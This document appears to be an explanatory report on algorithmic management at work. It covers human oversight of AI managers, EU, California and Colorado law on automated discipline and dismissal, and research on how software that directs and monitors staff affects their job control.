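Naming someone achieves little if the person has no power. A firm may be tempted to appoint a junior employee, who then takes the blame for decisions they could not control, or a committee whose members each assume that somebody else has checked. If the named person has not changed any of the AI manager's limits or stopped any of its instructions in six months, the firm should ask whether they have enough time and authority. The firm also needs a deputy to cover holidays and a successor when the person leaves.

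The firm then needs a log of instructions and the reasons for them. For each instruction, the log should contain the goal and limits in force, the data the software used, the words the worker saw, the software version, and any objection. It should also record who approved the instruction and how long they had it open. The reasons are the hardest to record, because a language model's explanation of its decision is unreliable. An investigator with the original data can instead rerun the decision with one fact changed. If the software no longer assigns the cleaning at 5:50 when the recorded time is changed to 20 minutes, the bad record probably caused the accident. The investigator should repeat the test, because a language model may answer differently each time.

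A log can't prevent accidents if nobody reads it until one happens. The bakery's records had shown impossibly fast cleanings for months. The log may be useless to an injured worker if only the vendor can open it, or if the vendor deletes entries after 30 days. Workers may stop writing down objections if the employer uses the log to rate them, so the employer should promise not to.

Appeals should go to someone who did not approve the decision, since the person who approved it has a reason to defend it. At the bakery this could be the manager of another shift, with access to the log and the power to reverse the decision. A worker who thinks a task is dangerous must be able to refuse it right away, without losing rating points while the dispute is settled. The results of appeals must also reach whoever can change the software, as they did on Wikipedia. If five workers win appeals about cleaning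 times and only their ratings are restored, the sixth will get the same instruction.

An appeal does little good if the person who hears it asks the same software for advice or reports to the manager who approved the decision. It can also take too long, since a worker who wins back a lost shift after three weeks may already have missed a rent payment. In a firm of six people, the owner has probably approved every decision, so someone outside the firm may have to hear appeals.

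Someone on every shift should have the power to suspend the AI manager, completely or for one kind of task, without asking permission. Suppose an hour's stoppage costs a bakery $2,000 and a serious injury would cost it $400,000. Even if only the firm's money mattered, stopping for an hour would be worthwhile whenever it prevented a risk of serious injury above 0.5%. But a supervisor whose bonus depends on output will notice the $2,000 much more than a 1% risk of injury. She may never use her power unless the firm promises not to hold good-faith stoppages against her.

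The power to switch off the software is also hard to use if nobody can do the work without it. ClueBot NG, a bot that undoes damaging edits on Wikipedia, went down for four periods in early 2011, each lasting days to weeks. Geiger and Halfaker found that the time taken to undo such edits almost doubled. Wikipedia could tolerate the delay because people and other tools still did some of the work. A bakery whose supervisors have forgotten how to plan a shift might leave unsafe software running because it has no alternative. The bakery could keep a simple paper rota and practise using it one night a month.

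The contract should require the vendor to disclose what the software optimises and what records it learns from, let the customer set limits that the software can't override, and give notice of updates. It should also require the vendor to warn all its customers when the software gives one of them a dangerous instruction. The bakery might then have learned about ten-minute cleanings from another bakery's experience before its own worker got hurt.

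A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, and the vendor's standard contract may make the customer responsible for every instruction. After an accident, the vendor can blame the customer's settings while the customer blames the vendor's defaults. If the vendor built its product on another company's language model, it may also be unable to explain a change in the product's behaviour. A customer that can't negotiate can still keep the software away from dangerous tasks and rerun its own tests, including the one with the broken lock, after each update.

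## What the law requires when software directs, disciplines or dismisses workers

The law in some places requires protections that a careful employer would set up anyway, such as notices, human review and appeals. The requirements depend on where the worker is, whether they count as an employee, and what the software decides. The EU, California and Colorado all let software give people orders, and their rules are strictest about dismissal.

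| Rules | Whom they protect at work | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Anyone whose personal data the employer processes | In force since 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive, EU | People who work through digital labour platforms | Four states met the 2 December deadline |
| AI Act, EU | People affected by "high-risk" AI systems | Workplace duties start on 2 December 2027 |
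| SB 947, California | Employees facing discipline or dismissal | Signed, starts on 1 July 2027 |
| Privacy rules on automated decisions, California | Workers at larger businesses | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| Civil rights rules on automated decisions, California | Job applicants and employees | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| Automated decisions law, Colorado | People affected by important decisions, including about jobs | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

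### Which systems the law covers

The GDPR applies to the simple canteen program as much as to a language model, because both process data about identifiable people. Article 22, its rule on automated decisions, covers only a *solely automated decision*, meaning one made without real human involvement, and only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously. A dismissal clearly has such effects, but being given the early shift on Tuesday probably doesn't.

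The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to decide on promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate staff, or to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A program that saves the best orders for couriers who rarely decline would therefore be high-risk, but one that offers each order to the nearest courier probably would not. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the act does not cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI. This could exclude a rota program that only follows rules written by people, even if those rules are harsh.

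An employer that tells a general-purpose chatbot to assign shifts according to punctuality may legally become the *provider* of a high-risk system. The employer would then have the heavier duties that normally fall on the developer, including testing and technical documentation.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems. The act's ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

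The Platform Work Directive covers platforms that organise paid work for customers through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Its main rules on algorithms also protect the self-employed, so a courier doesn't have to win a dispute about her employment status first. The directive also presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five as independent contractors.

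A directive normally takes effect through national laws, and most member states don't have theirs yet. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed the deadline. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December, and Haász (2026) also lists Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. According to Szabová (2026) in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, the Czech Republic published a draft in August and expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027. France's labour minister had said the country would be late. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

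The delay matters because a worker usually can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is in national law. A courier in Berlin, for example, can't simply cite the directive to get her account back. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, and a worker may be able to claim damages from the state. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that miss the deadline, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in putting a directive on whistle-blowers into national law.

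Ordinary employees have no equivalent of the Platform Work Directive. Angene (2026) reports in *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* that Germany does not plan to extend its version beyond platform work. The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could fill part of this gap. The Commission opened a second round of consultation on the act in July 2026 but had not proposed it by 30 November. Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Adoption by the Commission would only produce a proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on, so employers can't yet plan around its wording.

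California's SB 947 applies to public and private employers of any size. It covers *automated decision systems*, defined as processes derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce something like a score or recommendation, assist or replace human judgement, and materially affect people. Databases and calculators don't count. The law protects employees, which probably excludes most of the state's app couriers, because Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, lets platforms treat them as independent contractors under certain conditions.

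Earlier drafts of SB 947 would have protected more people. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's June analysis, *SB 947* (2026), describes a version that also covered "deactivation", the usual word for closing a platform worker's account. The final text, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces alongside the amendments, replaces "worker" with "employee" almost throughout and drops deactivation from the main rules. "Deactivation" remains in one clause about the burden of proof, perhaps by mistake.

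### What employers must tell workers

The Platform Work Directive requires a platform to tell people in writing, by their first working day, what its systems monitor and what kinds of decisions those systems make or support. The platform must also explain the main factors behind those decisions and the grounds for suspending an account. A message that mentions only "violating platform rules", like the one the invented courier got, would not be enough.

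The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain in understandable terms how it actually used the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. The canteen program could easily meet this requirement by showing C the six possible allocations and their times, but a language model's account of its own reasons might not qualify, because it is unreliable.

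Once its duties for high-risk systems start, the AI Act will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

California's first "No Robo Bosses" bill failed mainly because of its notice requirements. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), known as SB 7, would have made employers notify workers in advance about automated systems used for employment decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, quotes his objection to "unfocused notification" requirements. He thought they would burden businesses that used even harmless tools, and that the bill did not target actual misuse. The successor bill, SB 947, omits the advance notice requirement, according to Fisher Phillips (2026), another law firm.

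SB 947 requires the employer to give written notice when telling an employee about the disciplinary decision or dismissal. The notice must be a separate document in plain language, state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result, and give a contact. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Earlier drafts would have entitled employees to a copy of the last 12 months of that data.

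These duties apply only if the employer "primarily" relied on the system, and the law does not define the word. A manager who gives a customer's complaint slightly more weight than a productivity score may not have to send a notice. The employee would then never learn about the score and would have no reason to challenge the manager's judgement of how much it mattered.

Rules from California's privacy agency fill some of this gap. They require larger businesses to give notice before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including allocating work to employees. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that a law signed alongside SB 947 requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination.

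### Decisions that software may not make alone

Article 22 of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions with serious effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis at work, because employees can seldom refuse freely. An employer with thousands of people on changing shifts might argue that automatic scheduling is necessary for their employment contracts, but it would have more trouble arguing the same for automatic dismissal.

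An employer might also try to avoid the ban by having a vendor's software produce only a score and leaving the final decision to a manager. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman credit after receiving SCHUFA's estimate of how likely she was to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

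The case was about lending, but the reasoning applies to the workplace too. If a vendor rates warehouse workers from 0 to 100 and managers dismiss nearly everyone below 20, the rating itself may count as the decision. Article 22 may then still apply even if a manager signs each dismissal.

Under the Platform Work Directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract, and any other decision that harms them as much. The GDPR's three exceptions do not allow platforms to leave these decisions to software. The directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to process certain data, including data about people's emotional state, their private conversations, and anything collected while they are not working or offering to work. Platforms may not use such systems to predict whether someone will join a union.

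SB 947 bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. It also bans using one to infer protected characteristics, such as race, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then penalise them for it. The Assembly passed the bill 53–14 on 30 August 2026 and the Senate approved it 28–10 the next day, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Newsom signed it on 30 September.

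The directive and SB 947 set their clearest limits at step four of the four-step scale of authority, where software disciplines or dismisses workers. They do much less about step three, where a refusal quietly leads to worse shifts or fewer orders. If losing orders hurts a courier as much as a suspension would, the directive would require a human decision, but platforms and couriers will surely disagree about when that point is reached.

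### What counts as real human involvement

Companies could easily evade all these rules if having a person click to approve the software's decision were enough to comply. The leading case on this point concerns drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had made the decisions, because two members of a specialist Uber team had to agree before the company closed an account. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about several of the drivers. It found the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

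The court wanted evidence that the reviewers had examined the case and were able to judge it, so human involvement alone was not enough. In related rulings on the same day, it held that other automated processes affected drivers enough to fall under Article 22, including how Uber allocated rides and how the ride-hailing company Ola scored the likelihood of fraud. The companies had to explain these systems to the drivers who asked.

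Regulators and legislators describe the human's role in different words:

| Rules | What the person must do or be able to do |
|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidance on the GDPR | Consider all the relevant data, with the authority and competence to change the decision |
| AI Act | Understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it |
| Platform Work Directive | Override decisions, with training and protection from punishment for doing so |
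| California's privacy rules | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
| SB 947 | Corroborate the output, using the data behind it or other information |

SB 947 requires the least. The version in the June committee analysis required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, but the final text lets the reviewer use the same data that the system used. Suppose a time clock runs ten minutes fast and the software recommends dismissing a worker for lateness. A manager who checks only the clock's records will find the late arrivals and can honestly confirm the recommendation, even though the worker or the door camera footage could have shown that she was on time.

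CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a person will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The statute permits the reviewer to use these sources but does not require it. Following the firm's advice is still safer than doing the legal minimum, because an employer may not use an output that its reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, and a reviewer who looks only at the clock's records is unlikely to find anything wrong.

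An employer that wants to satisfy the stricter tests should be able to prove that the reviewer of each dismissal had evidence besides the software's recommendation, heard the worker's side, had enough time, and could have rejected the recommendation without asking permission. It also helps to show how often reviewers reject recommendations. A court is unlikely to care how carefully the company wrote its policy if one manager has approved 400 deactivations in a row at a minute each. An employer should treat the legal test as a minimum, since reviewers often miss errors even when they try to catch them.

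The dismissal at Andon Market would probably pass, since people at the lab knew the case and could have kept the worker on. If the same thing happened after 1 July 2027 and the lab relied primarily on Luna's recommendation, the lab would also have to give the worker the written notice.

### Who can appeal

Where the GDPR allows a solely automated decision because of a contract or consent, Article 22 gives the person the right to demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 doesn't apply if the employer has a human reviewer who is genuinely involved in the decision, so the worker then has no right under that article to another human review afterwards.

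Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform that suspends a worker must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect and name a contact who can discuss the decision. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision broke the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

Such appeals could help many people. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported and don't show how many of the others were wrongly deactivated but never cleared. A courier could still go two weeks without income, because the directive doesn't require the platform to keep the account open while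 it considers the request.

Under SB 947, an employee gets a contact, can ask for the description of their data, and can complain to the state's labor commissioner, but has no right of appeal. The AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but an explanation doesn't itself reverse a decision.

Colorado's new law goes further than California's here. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. Under the new law, people who receive an adverse decision about a matter such as employment will be able to get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable. The attorney general enforces the law, and workers can't sue under it.

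### Who is liable

Under all of these laws, the employer remains responsible for an unlawful dismissal even if a vendor's software recommended it or carried it out. Under the GDPR, workers can claim compensation and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

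Penalties under SB 947 are far smaller, at $500 per violation. The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, but workers can't sue under it, although an earlier draft would have let them. Suppose a proper review takes a manager two hours and costs $120. If the employer considered only a single $500 penalty, skipping the review would be cheaper unless the chance of being caught were above 24%. The real risk is greater, because one dismissal could involve several violations and the authorities can also seek reinstatement or punitive damages. Once the authorities show that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

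Software vendors have traditionally been harder to hold liable, because they don't employ the person who loses the job. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, may change that. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

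In July 2024 the court let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of screening and rejecting applicants. In May 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. The case is also about hiring, but a vendor whose software picks people for dismissal could face the same argument. California's civil rights rules likewise treat some vendors as employers' agents, and they require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years.

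In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling gives vendors a similar reason to worry, because whoever produces a decisive score may be making the automated decision. A new EU product liability directive covers physical injuries, treats software as a product, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The bakery worker who lost two fingers might then have a claim against the vendor if the software was defective. The directive would not help someone who lost only a job.

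Discrimination law can also apply to systems that the rules on automation don't cover. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. The court did not need to decide how automated the system was.

### A suspended courier and an office worker

Suppose an app suspends a courier because its software flagged her for possible fraud. Elsewhere, a program assigns most of the late shifts to an insurance clerk, a permanent employee on a fixed salary, because it has detected that she rarely complains.

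| Place | Courier suspended by an app | Clerk given shifts by software |
|---|---|---|
| EU state that has implemented the directive | A person must decide, give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks | GDPR now, if the effect is serious enough; AI Act duties from December 2027 |
| EU state that has not | GDPR rights only, plus any national rules | The same as above |
| California | Probably outside SB 947 as a contractor; some privacy rights from January 2027 | A privacy notice from January 2027, if the employer is large enough; SB 947 only if discipline or dismissal follows |

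The courier's protection depends most on where she works. In Estonia or Italy, she can demand reasons from a person. In Berlin, she can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did in Amsterdam, but they won only after about two years and an appeal. In Los Angeles, California's new law against robot bosses probably doesn't apply to her, even though closing a courier's account is the best-known form of dismissal by software.

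Nobody has disciplined the clerk, so under the GDPR she would have to show that the late shifts affect her about as seriously as a legal decision would. The Amsterdam court's view of ride allocation helps her a little, but drivers lose income when they get worse rides, while her salary stays the same. She would have a better case if late shifts meant she could no longer collect her children. The program allocates work by individual behaviour, so it should count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act will require her employer to inform her about the program and have a person oversee it, but it won't give her a right to a fair share of the late shifts. As Aloisi and De Stefano observe, software can comply with data protection law and still produce unfair schedules.

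National labour law may protect a clerk better than any rule about AI. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect, has a right to co-decide when the working day starts and ends and whether the employer may introduce technology that can monitor staff, so the employer can't simply impose such technology if the council objects. But many workplaces have no council, and a clerk in California has no general equivalent. California's privacy rules would require her employer to tell her about the software, but the employer can refuse to let staff opt out of automated work allocation if the system works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

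### Employers' objections and unions' demands

Employers object to the breadth and cost of such laws. CDF Labor Law calls SB 947's definition of automated systems very broad and says the bill's duties add to existing regulations. It advises employers to list every tool that scores, ranks, flags, schedules or evaluates workers, including vendors' tools. For a small firm with five rented programs and no lawyer, making this list could cost more than the reviews.

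This objection was more convincing against SB 7. A notice about every scheduling program would cost money and give most workers little useful information. SB 947 requires a notice only when a decision harms someone and the software was the main basis for it. An employer that disciplines 200 people a year mainly on the basis of software would spend about $24,000 on reviews at $120 each, and a careful employer would already be spending much of that. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because employers can't reliably tell when reliance becomes "primary", though they can avoid the problem by reviewing every dismissal in which software played a part.

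Unions think the new laws cover too little. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions in California won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. But Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said there was still work to do on health care and human oversight. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, described software that scores her empathy and has trouble with her hoarse voice. SB 947 would matter to her if a low score led to discipline, but it doesn't stop the scoring.

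European unions are partly defending what they have already won. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) insists that the presumption of employment is "not up for renegotiation", and Stawiska reports that unions warn some governments plan to use the new rules to weaken existing labour law. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who directs the Brussels office of two Finnish union federations, fears the political climate will weaken the coming workplace rules too.

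Aloisi and De Stefano's proposals for the Quality Jobs Act would give the insurance clerk much of what she lacks. Employers would have to assess risks to health, equality and autonomy before introducing a system, whether or not it counted as AI. Workers would get independent human review, and employers would have to suspend harmful systems. They also want collective bargaining over a system's design, because workers have no real influence if they are told about it shortly before installation. Employers would reasonably ask how often they must repeat the assessment and whether a two-line change to a rota needs one. Matching the duty to the harm a system could do would resolve much of this uncertainty.

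In California, unions can already bargain for more than the statute provides. SB 947 lets a union contract waive the law, but only if the contract does so explicitly, sets wages and working conditions, and itself protects workers from algorithmic management. A union at the clerk's company could use the waiver to give up the notice about dismissals, which few members will ever receive, in exchange for a limit on late shifts. The union would need to be sure that the company's human review of dismissals was good enough without the law.

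## How direction by software changes workers' control over their jobs

A limit on late shifts would give the insurance clerk some say over when she works. *Job control* is the extent to which workers decide what they do, in what order, how, and how fast. In the domination argument, job control is a question of power. Health researchers study it because people in demanding jobs seem to cope worse when they have little control.

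### Demands and control

Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, proposed that strain depends on how a job's demands combine with the worker's control over it. Earlier studies that looked at heavy demands and low control separately had produced contradictory results. Karasek tested the proposal on national surveys from Sweden and the United States. In this *demand–control model*, demands include a heavy workload and time pressure, and control includes the chance to use skills as well as to make decisions.

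| | Much control | Little control |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | "Active" job, such as a head chef | "High-strain" job, such as a call-centre worker with a script and a long queue |
| Low demands | "Low-strain" job, such as a piano tuner who picks her own appointments | "Passive" job, such as a guard at a quiet car park |

*Examining the Association Between Occupational Strain and Risk of Angina Pectoris* explains that the model predicts the most illness in high-strain jobs and the least in low-strain jobs.

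The model also includes a bolder idea, which *The Demand–Control Model and Pupils’ Aggressive Behaviour towards Teachers* calls the buffer hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a heavy workload exhausts workers less when they have more control over their work. Suppose a heavier workload raises exhaustion by three points on a ten-point scale for workers with little control. If the hypothesis is right, the same workload might add only one point for workers with a lot of control, and an employer could make it bearable by letting people organise it themselves. If the hypothesis is wrong, the workload adds three points for everyone, and the employer has to reduce it.

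The evidence for the buffering effect is shaky. *Karasek's (1979) job demands-control model* (2010), a review, calls most research on the model inconsistent. *A Person-Centered Approach to the Job Demands–Control Model* notes that Karasek wrote in 1989 that the effect was not the model's main point. *Chronic Occupational Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation* also cites a review of 496 studies that differed substantially in how they defined a high-strain job.

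Evidence on heart disease is more consistent, but the effect is small. *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease* followed 1.66 million Danish employees and estimated strain from their occupations, so unhappy workers could not bias the result by exaggerating their strain. Those in high-strain occupations had a 10% higher risk, or roughly 1.5 extra cases a year per 10,000 people. People who had just left a high-strain occupation had a 20% higher risk than people who had never been in one, but some may have changed jobs because they were already ill. *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* pooled 21 studies of job strain and also found a raised risk. However, only 22% of the individual estimates were statistically significant, and studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

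### What the software decides

AI that automates a task changes which tasks are left in a job. Nurski and Hoffmann point out in *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs* that when AI takes over management, it also affects workers' control over their jobs, with consequences for their autonomy, skill use and workload.

Suppose a warehouse worker has to collect 600 items in seven and a half hours, or one every 45 seconds. If the software checks only the daily total, she can hurry in the morning and slow down when her back starts to hurt. She can't vary her pace like this if her scanner counts down 45 seconds for every item. The countdown moves her towards a high-strain job because she has less control over the same workload.

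A warehouse worker whose scanner lists 20 items can leave the heavy ones until last, but she can't choose the order if it shows one item at a time. The scanner may also prescribe her route. That route is probably shorter than the one she would choose, but she may know that a forklift is blocking the third aisle.

Software can also remove unplanned breaks. Suppose a worker handles 30 lists of 20 items a day and used to wait a minute for each list. If a program sends the next list immediately, she loses those 30 short pauses and has time to handle another 40 items. This is *work intensification*, meaning more effort or more tasks in the same working time. If the program also records every minute without a scan as idle, she may stop talking to colleagues or put off going to the toilet.

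Finally, she may lose the chance to explain a delay. A torn label can slow her down by three minutes, and a supervisor who saw it happen would probably ignore it. A program that records only times will count those minutes against her unless the employer gives her a way to report the label.

An employer can change all of these settings. The software could choose her lists and let her decide the order, the route and the pace within the shift.

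### What the experiments found

Experiments are the best way to find out how direction by software affects workers, but *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* says that real AI management is hard to imitate in a laboratory.

In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez ran a laboratory experiment at three German manufacturing firms. Workers tried a simulated management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve job quality.

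The main result is therefore an agreement, not a measured effect on a working factory. Aloisi and De Stefano make a stronger claim, that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. German works councils also have legal powers that give managers a reason to compromise, so consultation may achieve less where workers can only comment. Milanez, who also worked on the OECD's survey of managers, calls for research with more participants, sectors and countries.

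In a field experiment reported in *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, Kyung recruited delivery riders from a large Asian riders' union who worked for the app with 60% of the local market. Kyung randomly varied whether the algorithm assigned a rider's orders, offered a list to choose from, or played no part in the decision.

Riders who chose orders from a list took longer to deliver than those who were assigned orders, but made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also felt more skilled and autonomous than either of the other groups. A short list of sensible options may therefore give people a greater sense of control than leaving them to sort through every option.

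The platform has to weigh the riders' gains against slower deliveries. It's also unclear what would happen if every rider could choose their trips, because somebody would still have to take the long uphill ones.

### Assignment is different from monitoring

Surveys cover far more workers than these experiments and can examine each function of the software separately. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses its 2024 survey to compare employees who have a computer program handling their tasks, hours or performance with employees who don't.

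| What the program does | Share of EU employees | Link with job strain | Among people in strained jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors performance | 19% | Among the strongest | More exhaustion and work–family conflict, less engagement |
| Allocates tasks | 18% | Weakest | No clear difference |
| Sets working hours | 10% | Among the strongest | Slightly milder effects |

Eurofound defines strain as demands that exceed a worker's resources, which include support and skill use as well as autonomy. Its measure is therefore broader than Karasek's.

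In the row on working hours, people with automated schedules are more likely to have strained jobs, but among people who already have such jobs, those with automated schedules do slightly better. Perhaps a program makes hours more predictable in jobs that were already chaotic. This benefit was only marginally significant, so an employer shouldn't count on it. The extra harm that came with monitoring was statistically clearer but also small.

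A second European survey complicates these results, which seem to show that task allocation is not to blame for most of the harm. Using the Joint Research Centre's survey of workers across the EU, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that, overall, workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, had more difficulty taking breaks and reported more stress. Algorithmic management was most strongly linked to lost discretion and intensified work where software regulated how people carried out tasks and how fast.

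The two findings are compatible. A program that gives the warehouse worker her next list allocates tasks, while one that counts down 45 seconds per item also directs how she does them. An employer who wants to protect workers' control over their jobs should therefore treat task allocation, the method and pace of work, and monitoring as separate decisions.

Many workers are subject to several forms of monitoring and direction at once. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found that some combinations had no significant implications for working conditions, but that workers subject to all the forms they identified had generally worse conditions. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) puts this group at 2% of EU workers. Automatic scheduling and task allocation are more common, at 24% and 21%.

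The country people work in also seems to matter. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) found the links with lower autonomy and more intense work almost exclusively in central and eastern EU states, while results in western states were generally neutral. The paper attributes this difference to labour market institutions, such as unions and employment rules. This is plausible, but the two groups of countries also differ in wages and industries.

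### Call centres, warehouses and gig work

Call centres are a clear example of monitoring linked to pay. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices recorded constantly, typically so that software could analyse the sentiment of each call.

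Representatives said the resulting scores could change the variable part of pay by up to 40%, which would be £100 on a monthly bonus of £250. Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation since the software arrived. Representatives suspected that it might penalise accents or disadvantage neurodivergent staff, but the interviews can't show whether it does. Many managers did not understand the scoring well either, so they could hardly tell workers how to improve.

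In some call centres, workers could ask a manager to review a bad score, and they felt less negative about the software where this was easy. Pannini and Benassi think a manager's ability to correct the AI's mistakes is central to whether workers consider the AI fair.

*Computer in command* (2024), from the European centre-left think tank FEPS, surveyed over 6,000 union members in the Nordic countries, in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing. About 76% experienced at least one form of algorithmic management, and they reported less autonomy, more work and more stress. The main result combines different forms of algorithmic management, so it can't show whether task assignment or monitoring was responsible. TUAC notes that in Nordic countries the harm was smaller where workers had substantial influence over company decisions.

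Whether a fast pace injures warehouse workers is disputed. In December 2024, staff of a US Senate committee reported that an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, had found a link between pace and injuries. Amazon replied that a second team had reviewed the analysis and found it invalid. An employer can check its own data for such a link by comparing injuries in weeks with different targets, while accounting for the number of new staff and the hours worked.

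*Perceived Algorithmic Control and Work Engagement in Platform Gig Work* found that gig workers who reported more standard guidance had less exhaustion and less role stress, which is stress from unclear or conflicting expectations. Those who reported more tracking and restrictions on their behaviour had more of both. A courier may welcome an app that shows her the entrance to a large hospital but resent one that penalises her for taking a different street.

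### What workers can gain

Workers can benefit from flexibility as well as clear guidance. *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time* notes that platform work may give people flexible hours and access to income, even as it changes who controls the work. A parent who can log in after the school run has more control over when she works than most office staff do, though she has less if the best-paid orders come only in the evening.

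Software can also make supervision less arbitrary. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that workers in the Alibaba warehouse were more productive when they believed a machine had assigned their lists, and that the effect was largest among those most sensitive to fairness. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when workers lose control of their pace or method.

Even monitoring by software can be fairer than the human monitoring it replaces. A supervisor who listens to five of a call-center worker's 500 monthly calls may happen to pick her worst one, which then makes up a fifth of the evidence. Software that scores all 500 gives that call much less weight. But if the software misjudges her accent, scoring more calls doesn't help, because the same error affects every call.

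*Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, a review of earlier research, found that monitoring had mixed effects on motivation, which seemed to be positive mainly in simple, repetitive tasks. Monitored employees were also less satisfied with their jobs than others, though the effect of more intensive monitoring was not always statistically significant.

### Why the surveys can't settle the cause

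Firms with poor conditions may be the first to buy monitoring software. For example, suppose 1,000 workers are in rushed depots, where 40% are exhausted, and 1,000 are in calm ones, where 10% are. The software has no effect on anyone, but managers in rushed depots like it more, so they use it to monitor 700 of their workers, compared with 200 in the calm depots.

| | Workers | Exhausted | Share |
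|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 900 | 300 | 33% |
| Not monitored | 1,100 | 200 | 18% |

A survey could find almost twice as much exhaustion among monitored workers even if switching off the software would help nobody, because their depots may already have been more rushed before the software arrived. Researchers can adjust for occupation and sector, but they seldom know how rushed a depot was beforehand.

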